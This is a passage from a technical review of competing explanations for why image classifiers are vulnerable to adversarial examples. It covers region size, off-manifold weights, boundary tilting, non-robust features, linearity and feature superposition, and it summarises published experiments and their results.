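The formula can also miss closer errors. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an "indri" at 0.024.

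The relevant size is the share of a photograph's surroundings that the network mislabels, which could be 1% whether the wrong class fills most of the cube or almost none of it. The network can mislabel at most about 3 in 10 million noisy copies at σ = 0.1 if a typical copy is to be more than 0.5 from an error. These results support a local version of the large-region explanation, in which wrong regions take up too much of the space around each photograph, but not the claim that confident regions are too large in the cube as a whole.

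### Why people can still be robust

People recognise most photographs after any change within the usual limits, so the theorems cannot rule out a robust classifier of photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) derive a condition that the data must meet for such a classifier to exist. They place all images in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 and suppose that some classifier resists L2 changes up to ε on all but a share δ of the images. At least one class must then have at least 1 − δ of its images in a set of volume at most C · exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

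Pal's team proves that a robust classifier exists if the classes concentrate in sets of small volume that lie more than 2ε apart, except for a small overlap. The distance condition is needed because two classes could concentrate in the same place. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues find that their image classes are concentrated enough, but they consider the separation between classes generally impossible to check for real images.

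An example by Pal and colleagues shows that a class can avoid the limits set by the impossibility theorems without any change in the size of its region. The images of the class lie in a cap on a sphere of radius 1, and their distances from the cap's center are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Only 10% of them are within 0.01 of the cap's edge, in any number of dimensions. If the images filled the cap evenly, practically all of them would be that close to the edge in 3,072 dimensions. Pal and colleagues recommend designing classifiers around small-volume regions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that small learned regions cause brittleness.

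Dai and Gifford's theorem applies to people. If a person labels only meaningful images, these make up less than half of all possible images, so a small change to nearly any of them can make it meaningless. Dai and Gifford illustrate this with line drawings, which carry meaning in relatively few pixels. However, most images that a person could label presumably contain nearly as much static as the person can tolerate. Clean photographs and drawings are exceptions, and a clean photograph would stay recognisable with much more static added.

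## Sparse data instead of sparse class regions

Training photographs vary along only a few of the directions in image space. Several explanations of adversarial examples start from this fact instead of from the size of the learned classes. The training data determine how a network labels images along the directions in which photographs vary, but its labels along the other directions depend on something else, such as its random initial weights. A class region can then be enormous and still have a boundary very close to every photograph.

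### Weights that training never changes

A linear classifier with two classes shows the effect most simply. Its score for an image x, with coordinates measured from the centre of the cube, is

s(x) = w_1 x_1 + … + w_D x_D

It chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative, so each class has half of image space. Let y_i be +1 or −1 according to the correct class of training image x_i. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

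Δw = α · (c_1 y_1 x_1 + … + c_n y_n x_n)

where α is the step size and each c_i is a positive number, largest for the images that the classifier gets most wrong. The change is a sum of multiples of training images. If those images all lie in a flat 20-dimensional subspace of the CIFAR-10 cube, every change to the weights lies in it too. The part of w that points in the other 3,052 directions, the off-manifold weights, keeps its random starting values however long training lasts.

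These leftover weights add nothing to the score of any photograph, so they don't affect accuracy. But if they start with a standard deviation of 0.1, their combined length is 0.1 × √3,052, or about 5.5. An attacker who moves an image along them changes the score by 5.5 per unit of distance, and overturns a score of 1 with a step of about 0.18, a tenth of the longest change that the 8/255 limit allows. If the attacker changes every coordinate by the same amount, about one brightness step per coordinate is enough. A random step of length 0.18 typically changes the score by only 0.02.

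Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for small neural networks. They use a common starting rule that gives each first-layer weight a standard deviation of 1/√D, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10. The leftover part of a single neuron then has a length of about 1. If k of the m neurons respond to an image and ℓ directions are off the manifold, the network's score changes along those directions at a rate of at least

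√( kℓ / (2mD) )

With half of the neurons active and 20-dimensional data, this rate is about 0.5. If it stayed constant, a score of 1 would change sign within a distance of about 2.

Their second theorem guarantees that the label flips and that one direction works for every image. But for images the size of CIFAR-10's, it only covers networks with at most eight hidden neurons. If a quarter of the neurons help the attacker, the step guaranteed to flip the label is about 45 times the score. For a score of 1, that is twice the typical distance between two random images. The theorem supports the mechanism but doesn't predict how brittle a real network is.

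Melamed's team also tested the mechanism directly. They reduced handwritten digits to 32 dimensions, trained three-layer networks on them, and divided the starting weights of the first layer by increasing factors. Smaller starting weights moved the boundary farther away in the off-manifold directions and made unrestricted attacks harder, but had almost no effect on attacks within the 32 dimensions.

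Weight decay should also work, because it shrinks every weight a little at each step, even those that the data never change. After T steps, the leftover weights have shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^T, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and 78,000 steps, which is 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, about 2% remains. The step of 0.18 in the linear example would grow to about 9. But networks trained with weight decay are still brittle, so leftover starting weights can't be the whole explanation.

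Another problem is that adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were made for. Two networks with different random starts have unrelated leftover weights, so in the linear example, a step that changes one classifier's score by 1 would typically change the other's by about 0.02. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that the off-manifold parts of an attack are specific to one network and transfer poorly, and proposes suppressing them to make attacks transfer better. Whatever transfers must come from something the networks share, most obviously their training data.

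### Filling the empty space with noise

Paknezhad and colleagues attribute this brittleness to two factors combined. The first, which they call data sparsity, is that large parts of image space contain no training data. The second is that networks have many more parameters than they need, so they can learn many different boundaries through the empty parts with about the same accuracy. Some of these boundaries pass close to the photographs. They think the best boundary lies as far as possible from every class, with the probabilities changing gradually on the way to it.

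They contrast this with open-set recognition, the task of rejecting images from unknown classes, where researchers often want each class region to fit tightly around its training data. Such regions would be small and, according to the sparsity thesis, brittle. Paknezhad's team wants large regions with low confidence far from the data.

To test the hypothesis, they created unlabelled points around the training images by adding Gaussian noise. During training, they penalised the network for steep changes in output between any of these points or training images and a noisy neighbour. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 and for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The boundary distance is the average length of the shortest change found that alters the predicted class, as a share of the image's own length. The attack uses projected gradient descent.

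| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Boundary distance | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.17% | 1.23% | 1.49% |
| CIFAR-10, noise points and penalty | 83.96% | 3.29% | 43.60% |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 87.18% | 0.94% | 0.01% |
| Imagenette, noise points and penalty | 84.92% | 2.21% | 0.55% |
| Imagenette, adversarial training | 83.06% | 4.82% | 67.22% |

The apparently large CIFAR-10 gain was measured with a weaker test than AutoAttack. The choice of attack can change the result greatly. In the same experiments, one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 80.06% accuracy under a single-step attack but only 2.30% under the projected-gradient attack. On Imagenette, the method achieved almost nothing by itself, and adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by less than half a percentage point.

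The noise also probably doesn't fill the gaps where adversarial examples lie. Paknezhad's team set its standard deviation in each coordinate to three times the average distance between two training images. Taken literally, this means that across 3,072 coordinates, a typical noise point is 3 × √3,072, or about 166, times as far from its original image as another training image is on average. Adversarial examples are much closer to the original than other training images are.

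The team also tested a stronger penalty, which acts directly on the gradients of the network's output, with and without the noise points. Adding the points raised the boundary distance from 3.56% to 3.98% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.57% to 2.73% on Imagenette. Most of the gain therefore comes from smoothing the network's output, and little from filling empty image space. Injecting noise between the network's layers instead of into its images increased the distances further, to 4.42% and 4.21%. The experiments support the second half of the hypothesis, that equally accurate networks can differ greatly in robustness, much more strongly than the first half.

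### Tilting towards small variations

Real photographs don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, the 216 most important directions account for only 95% of the variation, and the rest is spread thinly over the other directions. Training can therefore change the weights along those other directions, including for the worse.

This is the boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin describe, and it can occur even when the data have some variance in every direction. Suppose the data are normally distributed, and their variance in one direction is a millionth of their variance across the boundary. Increasing the boundary's tilt towards that direction from 9 to 81 degrees then changes only 0.2% of the labels.

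They then asked what would make a classifier tilt. In an artificial task, the left half of every image was random static, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to look only at the right half. The smallest change that altered the classifier's label turned that half grey, so the classifier had no adversarial examples in the usual sense.

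Next they replaced 5% of the images with pure static, which no rule can label reliably. A classifier that could ignore some training errors tilted by about 3 degrees. One that had to label every training image correctly tilted by about 87 degrees, because it used accidental patterns in the static to memorise the corrupted images. As a result, faint changes that looked meaningless could fool it even on ordinary images.

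Handwritten 3s and 7s gave a similar result. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the penalty on large weights, the tilt grew from about 4 to 83 degrees, while the error rate on new digits was lowest at an intermediate penalty. At the weakest penalties, the classifier relied mainly on directions in which digits vary a little. It never tilted along directions in which digits don't vary at all, because its weights were built only from training images. This brittleness comes from overfitting, whereas in the example with leftover weights it comes from a lack of learning.

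The choice of units also matters. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits so that all directions had equal variance, the classifier's error rate fell to 1.5%, but changes of about 10^−18 were enough to fool it. The rescaling had magnified rounding errors in directions where the data should not have varied. Tanay and Griffin suggest that a curved version of the same tilting affects deep networks, but they tested only linear classifiers.

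### Dimples around the photographs

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes how such a curved boundary might form. In its analogy, natural images are a horizontal sheet of paper in a room, with cats and dogs scattered over it. According to the model, the network's boundary becomes a nearly horizontal surface that almost coincides with the paper, rather than the vertical walls one would expect between the cats and the dogs. The boundary first moves close to the sheet in a fast phase, then develops shallow dimples in a slower one, so that it passes just below each cat and just above each dog.

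An attacker then only has to push a cat image slightly downwards, at right angles to the sheet, instead of moving it across to the dog images. This would explain why the changes are so small and look like noise rather than a dog. Shamir's team saw both phases in two-layer networks with two or three input dimensions. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first rounds of training and then fluctuated. But it was already short before training, as one would expect in so many dimensions.

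Under the model, networks also develop steep gradients roughly perpendicular to the manifold. To check this, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into k numbers and reconstructs it. They measured how much of each adversarial change lay along the k directions in which the reconstruction could vary. But a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold. In a D-dimensional input space, it is on average about √(D/k) times as long as its on-manifold part, so the measured ratios need to be compared with that number.

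| Dataset | D | k | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio for adversarial changes | On-manifold attack, relative to an unrestricted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times as long |
| CIFAR-10 (two classes) | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times as long |
| ImageNet (two classes) | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times as long |

Adversarial changes are slightly more perpendicular than chance for CIFAR-10, and less perpendicular than chance for digits and ImageNet. The networks respond to off-manifold directions about as strongly as to any others, although photographs hardly vary along them. A classifier that ignored those directions would have a ratio of 1. Since the measurements don't show that training favours perpendicular gradients, they fit the dimpled manifold explanation less well than the simpler claim that training leaves the network's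 behaviour off the manifold to chance.

The example images are more persuasive than the ratios. When Shamir's team restricted the attack to the approximate manifold, the changes made sense to a person. For example, an aeroplane altered to be classified as a "bird" got shorter wings and a bird's colours. Off-manifold changes looked like noise. The team says the main fact the model does not explain is that adversarial examples transfer between networks.

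*GeoDetect* (2026) reports a related pattern in CLIP, where adversarial images produce internal vectors with unusually large components in the directions where ordinary images have the smallest ones. This pattern helps to detect adversarial images, but it was measured in the network's internal space, so it provides little evidence about the shape of classes in image space.

### Faint clues in thousands of directions

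If unused directions cause brittleness, then brittleness should depend mainly on the difference between D and the intrinsic dimension of the data. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) estimates that CIFAR-10 has between 9 and 32 intrinsic dimensions, depending on the method, so the difference is more than 3,000.

Haldar's team objects to the argument from leftover weights. As training continues, the scores of the training images keep growing, while the leftover weights don't change. In the linear example, a score of 10 would raise the necessary step from 0.18 to 1.8, and at full convergence the leftover weights would no longer matter. But growth becomes very slow, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores rise, so the team accepts that starting weights have some effect in practice.

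Haldar and colleagues' own explanation also applies to fully trained networks. In their model, each class consists of clusters in a few dimensions, and all images in a cluster share a small random shift in every coordinate of image space. The shift is too faint for a person to notice but reliably indicates the label, and a fully trained two-layer network uses it. An attacker can cancel the shift, or replace it with that of another class, by changing each coordinate very slightly. Haldar and colleagues prove that the network still labels new images correctly however large the gap is between the dimension of image space and that of the clusters, but that the change per coordinate needed to fool it tends to zero as the gap grows. The proof assumes that the centres of the clusters are nearly perpendicular to one another, which may not hold for photographs.

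Clues of this kind would also explain transfer, since different networks can learn the same shifts from the same data. But if the argument is right, deleting the redundant directions before training should make a network robust, and in earlier studies it didn't.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) try to explain that failure. They count every low-variance direction as off-manifold, whether or not it is useful. Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but a hummingbird has shorter wings than some insects, so a perfect classifier also has to check for a beak, which varies much less. A direction with a tenth of the standard deviation has a hundredth of the variance, so gradient descent needs roughly a hundred times as many steps to learn it properly. Until then, the classifier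 relies too heavily on wing length and its boundary runs close to many of the animals, even if it labels them all correctly.

The proofs cover linear models. The team reports large experimental gains in robustness from very long training and from second-order methods, which adjust each step to the curvature of the loss. Neither method used attacked images. The gains were smaller in networks that, like most modern image classifiers, use batch normalisation to rescale the signals between layers.

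These accounts disagree about what longer training does:

| Source of the brittleness | Effect of longer training | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover starting weights | Brittleness falls slowly | Smaller starting weights, weight decay |
| Memorised exceptions (tilting) | Brittleness rises | Stronger penalties on complexity |
| Faint shifts shared by each cluster | Brittleness remains | Fewer redundant directions |
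| Slow learning of low-variance features | Brittleness falls | Longer training, second-order methods |

The claims in the second and fourth rows can both be true. Training to the end pushes the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training image. If a real feature such as a beak separates the classes, that distance can be large for all images. If only accidental patterns separate a few corrupted images from the rest, the distance is tiny, and every ordinary image is also near the boundary.

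### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Not all adversarial examples leave the data manifold, but those from standard attacks almost always did in Stutz, Hein and Schiele's *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). They built a dataset with a known manifold by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. The point on the manifold nearest to an adversarial example was almost always the original letter, so the change was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They got the same result on real handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold with 50 neighbouring images. Chance would again produce much of this, because a random change to a 784-pixel image keeps about 97% of its length when its part along 50 directions is removed.

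Then they searched only along the manifold, by adjusting the settings used to generate an image instead of adjusting its pixels. They still found errors, but with much more difficulty. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an "8" or the collar of a pullover, but did not alter the true class. Gilmer and colleagues' network for concentric spheres also made errors on the spheres themselves.

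Salvatore and colleagues rightly conclude that leaving the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples, but the on-manifold examples behave like a different failure. Stutz's team varied the training set from 250 to 40,000 images and found that on-manifold errors are essentially ordinary generalisation errors, which become rarer as the network gets better at classifying new images. Robustness to the usual attacks didn't depend on how well the network generalised. One would expect this if extra training images cover the manifold more densely but don't cover the directions that lead away from it.

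### How many examples robustness takes

A shortage of examples can cause brittleness even if the data vary in every direction. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), by Schmidt and colleagues, shows this with two classes whose images have averages θ and −θ and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. An obvious method is to multiply each training example by its label, +1 or −1, and use the average as the classifier's weights. With n examples, each weight has an error of about σ/√n.

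On a new image, the errors in the d weights raise the score about as often as they lower it, so they mostly cancel. An attacker who may change each coordinate by ε can choose the harmful direction every time, and the errors then add up to a loss of about

0.8 · ε · d · σ / √n

Schmidt's team chose σ so that a single training example is enough for good ordinary accuracy. Resisting the attacker then requires a number of examples proportional to √d, a result the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) also derive. √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

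In this model, more data makes even ordinary training robust, because the noise provides examples in every direction. Photographs provide almost no examples off the manifold, which may be why extra data didn't have that effect in Stutz and colleagues' experiments.

Extra data does help when researchers combine it with adversarial training, which generates the missing off-manifold examples. Paknezhad and colleagues cite a study by Uesato's team that added unlabelled web pictures to CIFAR-10 and raised robust accuracy by 4%. Synthetic pictures have since replaced web pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network used 10,000 times as many images as the CIFAR-10 training set. Its robust accuracy is about 30 points higher than that of the adversarially trained network from 2018, but it is also much larger, so only part of the gain comes from the data.

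With few photographs, a network can learn to resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones. A generator trained on photographs produces more points on or near the manifold, and adversarial training enlarges the correctly labelled region around each of them. But even with 10,000 times as many training images, the network with the record for robustness still fails on many attacked images that people recognise.

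### What carries over from the sparsity thesis

The sparsity thesis and the data-sparsity claim both start from the fact that photographs occupy a tiny share of image space. The sparsity thesis holds that the classes a network learns are also small, while the data-sparsity claim holds that the network extends its classes over all the empty space, and that the boundary can come close to a photograph in directions the data don't cover.

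The data-sparsity claim therefore doesn't predict that images in smaller regions are easier to attack, that robust networks have larger confident regions, or that adding a class for static would make object classes more brittle. Like the relative version of the thesis, it implies that the learned region leaves out recognisable images near almost every photograph, but it also attributes this to sparse data.

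Like the relative version, the sparse-data explanation also predicts that networks fail on fog or a new camera if the training data lacked that variation. Fog changes brightness and contrast across the whole picture, and photographs already vary a great deal in both. Adversarial training can leave this gap open because the examples it supplies are of a different kind, all very close to the original photographs.

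The prediction about resolution carries over only in part. If the leftover weights in the linear example have a fixed standard deviation of 0.1, going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet size cuts the necessary step from 0.18 to 0.026. Melamed and colleagues' initialization instead keeps the combined length of those weights near 1 at any resolution, so the step also stays near 1. The faint shifts that Haldar and colleagues describe make higher resolution harmful only if the extra pixels carry new clues to the class. Tanay and Griffin enlarged digits by interpolation, which added almost no such clues, and the larger images were no easier to attack.

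## Explanations from the features that networks learn

Knowing the exact position, shape and size of every class region would not explain two facts about adversarial examples. First, an image altered to fool one network often fools others that started from different random weights, and these networks tend to choose the same wrong label. Second, the alterations carry enough information about the wrong class for a new network to learn from them to recognise real photographs of that class. Both facts suggest that attacks exploit patterns in the training images.

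### Networks that agree on the wrong answer

Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool a deep network, then gave the same images to two shallow classifiers: an RBF network and softmax regression, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pixels. When the deep network and softmax regression were both wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Classifiers that predicted wrong digits at random would agree about one time in nine, although some agreement beyond that is natural because certain digits look alike.

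The team also trained twelve deep networks from different random starts and averaged them. Attacks designed against the whole ensemble made it mislabel 91.1% of the digits, and attacks designed against only one of the twelve networks still made it mislabel 87.9%.

If regions assigned to the wrong class fill most of image space, every network probably has one near each photograph. But the same small change to a photograph won't necessarily move it into such a region for every network, because unrelated directions in image space are almost perpendicular. Networks that share adversarial examples must have decision boundaries oriented the same way near the same photographs.

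### Learning from mislabelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute this to what they call non-robust features. A feature f is any number computed from an image, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

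E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful non-robust feature helps classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it. Ordinary training favours any useful feature, whether it is the shape of an ear or a faint texture that nobody notices.

To show that such features exist, the team built a training set from adversarial examples:

1. Take a training photograph, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
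2. Change the photograph slightly until an ordinary trained network labels it "cat".
3. Store the altered photograph, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

In one version, the team chose each target class at random. In another, the team used a fixed rule, such as assigning "cat" to every dog.

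| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, target class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned what people see in these pictures would label every clean dog "cat" and get almost everything wrong. The network trained with this rule reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the faint changes that also holds for real photographs.

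Arbitrary holes in a class region would not produce this result. Suppose the original network responded to a pattern that no clean photograph contains. The attacker adds the pattern to pictures of dogs, and the new network learns to associate it with the label "cat". This doesn't help the new network classify clean photographs of cats, because they lack the pattern. If the holes lay in a different direction for each photograph, there would be no common pattern to learn. The experiment can work only if clean photographs of cats already contain a little of what the attacker adds to the pictures of dogs.

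Random starting weights along off-manifold directions therefore can't explain these attacks, but the faint shifts that Haldar and colleagues describe can, because all images in a cluster share those shifts.

The features account is compatible with measurements of region size, because it explains why a region of any size might have a boundary close to the photographs inside it. If photographs of cats and dogs differ only slightly along a feature the network relies on, the boundary between them has to lie close to both.

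This account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs can learn the same faint features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. They then measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of each design. The designs that learned more from the mislabelled images were also fooled more often.

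In a companion experiment, the team tried to remove the non-robust features from the training set. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's last-layer features matched those of the photograph. Training a new network on these images without adversarial examples gave good clean accuracy and some robustness. When the team built the images with an ordinary network instead, the newly trained network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. The same training procedure can therefore produce networks that differ in robustness, depending on which patterns the images contain.

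### Objections to the features account

Several research groups published responses in the online journal *Distill*. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initial sceptics replicated the findings and largely extended them.

Gabriel Goh pointed out that attacks might also add a little of the target class's robust features, and found that a network could get a small amount of accuracy from this leakage when the target classes were random. Leakage is less likely to explain the fixed-rule result, because there the visible content of each picture strongly indicates the wrong class.

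Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore arbitrary errors. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable.

Salvatore and colleagues defend their large-region explanation with two objections to the explanation based on non-robust features. First, they regard accepting a network's reliance on these features as giving up on making machine vision work like human vision. This is an argument about what researchers should aim for, and it doesn't show what causes brittleness. Second, they argue that non-robust features alone can't explain why robust networks have lower-dimensional confident regions overall, instead of merely ignoring particular features.

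But the features account could explain this too. If a network gives faint features a lot of weight, a search that starts from static needs to add only a faint pattern before the network classifies the image as a cat with high confidence, so the final images are as varied as the static. When the network ignores faint features, the search has to add large, coarse patterns, which make the final images resemble one another. Salvatore and colleagues' own analysis fits this explanation. Images from an ordinary network's confident regions vary about equally at fine and coarse scales, as static does. In more robust networks, coarse variation is more prominent, as it is in photographs.

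Both accounts therefore predict that confident regions shrink as networks become more robust. The relabelling result is harder to explain by large regions, because the size of a cat region doesn't imply that the smallest change that moves an image into it will resemble real cats.

Faint patterns are also easily lost in noise or blur, so relying on them could cause some of the errors on corrupted photographs, though the relabelling experiment doesn't test this.

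### Many small effects in one direction

The linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues describes how faint changes can have a large effect. Let a score be the weighted sum w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n, and let m be the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. An attacker who may change each coordinate by ε raises the coordinates with positive weights and lowers the rest. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total is

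ε · m · n

With random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the total is typically about ε · m · √n. For CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255, the attacker changes the score by about 96m, while random signs change it by about 1.7m. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a linear classifier that distinguishes the digits 3 and 7.

However, a large n alone does not make a classifier brittle, because the score of the original image is also a sum of n terms and can grow just as fast. This is why Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits were no easier to attack.

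To explain transfer, Goodfellow's team suggests that deep networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. The 84.6% agreement with softmax regression supports this, though the team notes that the resemblance doesn't account for all shared mistakes. This explanation also depends on the data, because different networks learn similar weights only if the training images contain the same useful patterns.

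Deep networks are not especially linear along the directions of adversarial attacks, which counts against the argument that linearity makes them brittle. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, used an algorithm that finds every point at which a straight line crosses from one linear piece of a ReLU network to the next. On several networks, they found more non-linearity along the direction of a single-step gradient attack than along random directions. Networks hardened with DiffAI, a method based on guaranteed bounds, were markedly more linear than undefended ones, the reverse of what one would expect if linearity caused brittleness.

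Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks with many small steps work better than single-step attacks. If the score were exactly linear, repeating the step would gain nothing. But small effects can add up even if the response isn't exactly linear. Brittleness comes from a steep response, which a linear score may or may not have.

The linearity account is also compatible with large class regions. It explains why a boundary can be close in one direction and far in most others, but not why the network is sensitive to that direction.

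### The same directions for recognition and attack

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) examined whether attackers exploit the same directions in image space that a network needs to classify ordinary images. They looked for the directions along which the boundary around each class curves most. Moving an image along one of these directions had much the same effect whatever the image showed. For example, adding faint diamond-shaped striping made one CIFAR-10 network classify pictures of deer and other objects as "frog".

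They then reduced the test images to their components along selected directions. Keeping only the most curved directions often preserved most of a network's accuracy, while keeping only the flattest did not. Standard attacks also lay largely in the directions that mattered most for accuracy. Attacks confined to other directions needed much larger changes to succeed.

Fawzi and colleagues had found that photographs hardly differ from one another along the most curved directions. Together, the two results suggest that a network gets much of its information from small differences, which an attacker can easily imitate. But in experiments by Jetley's team, attacks were most effective in the sets of directions that also preserved a recognisable picture of the object. The team therefore blames the network's simple response to its features rather than invisible features. The network adds up the amount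 of each feature, whether it comes from the object or from an attacker.

Discarding the vulnerable directions should therefore reduce accuracy. The team tested this on AlexNet by shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail. Accuracy dropped from 57.75% to 48.10%. Changes designed for the original network altered 41.65% of the labels, down from 100%. Making the changes ten times as long, which was still only about 1.5% of the length of an average image, raised that figure to 88.30%.

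Jetley and colleagues thus explain the shape of class regions, which are thin along the directions that the network uses to tell classes apart, but they do not address the regions' volume. Their claim that accuracy and vulnerability are inseparable is too strong for networks in general. Adversarial training has since produced CIFAR-10 networks with over 93% clean accuracy that withstand most attacks, although they are still less accurate than the best ordinary networks.

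### Interference between features

Two recent studies attribute brittleness to the way networks store features. A layer with n outputs has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most images, the network can represent more than n of them by letting their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Let a_i be the strength of feature i and v_i its direction, with length 1. When later layers read off feature j, they get

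a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j)

where the sum runs over all other features and measures the interference. On ordinary images it is small. But if 50 other features each overlap with a "cat" feature by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1, to the "cat" reading.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an artificial task. The input contains several numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A small linear network must pass the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The overlaps between the class directions predict which change works best, and gradient attacks found nearly that change, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). This is not very surprising, because a linear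 network's gradient points in roughly the predicted direction everywhere. A second result is more telling. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts at each tested limit produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

Superposition can also explain why attacks transfer between networks in this task. When the inputs were independent, networks from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of classes raised this to 33%. Correlations that linked all the classes in a ring forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

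For real images, the team narrowed the last layer of a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, and checked whether overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack changed the scores of uninvolved classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The high correlation in two dimensions is partly expected, because there are few ways to push an image towards one class and away from another. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy on unattacked images, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional network.

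Common CIFAR-10 networks have far more than ten dimensions in their last layer and are still brittle, so overlap between class directions is probably not their main weakness. Strong weight decay can reduce the number of dimensions a network effectively uses, and in Stevinson and colleagues' experiments this raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. But the correlation describes the pattern of an attack, not how small a successful attack can be. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

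Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability to attack, and adversarial training reduced both. These are the strongest results because Gorton and Lewis could control superposition directly.

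No one can do that in a real network, so for ImageNet Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's internal activity from a few active units, on ResNet-18 networks with different degrees of adversarial training. Activity in the more robust networks was easier to reconstruct, which they take as a sign of less superposition. It could also mean that robust networks extract less information from each image. Late in the network, adversarial images activated two to four times as many units as clean ones, as one would expect if attacks work through many unrelated features.

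Ilyas and colleagues hold that the attacker adds real but faint evidence for "cat", whereas under superposition the attacker may add traces of wheels and windows that the network confuses with a cat. Gorton and Lewis argue that the relabelling experiment would still work, because attacks contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. But a new network could apply what it learned from wheels and windows to real cats only if its own features overlapped in a similar way. The 98% transfer rate shows that this can happen in an artificial task with strongly correlated inputs, but not that it happens with photographs.

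Superposition would explain the shape of a class region, because the overlaps between features determine the directions in which the boundary comes close to an image. It would not explain how much of image space the region fills.

### Relying on a small part of the evidence

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a network may withstand input changes only 1/√d times as large as those the best possible classifier can withstand, where d is the number of input dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, this ratio is 1/55 for CIFAR-10 and 1/388 for ImageNet.

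The simplest theorem, in Gao and colleagues' 2024 version, assumes d training images in d dimensions. Each image consists of independent random numbers drawn from the standard bell curve and has a label of its own. The network must fit the images exactly, giving the correct class a score of 1 and all others 0.

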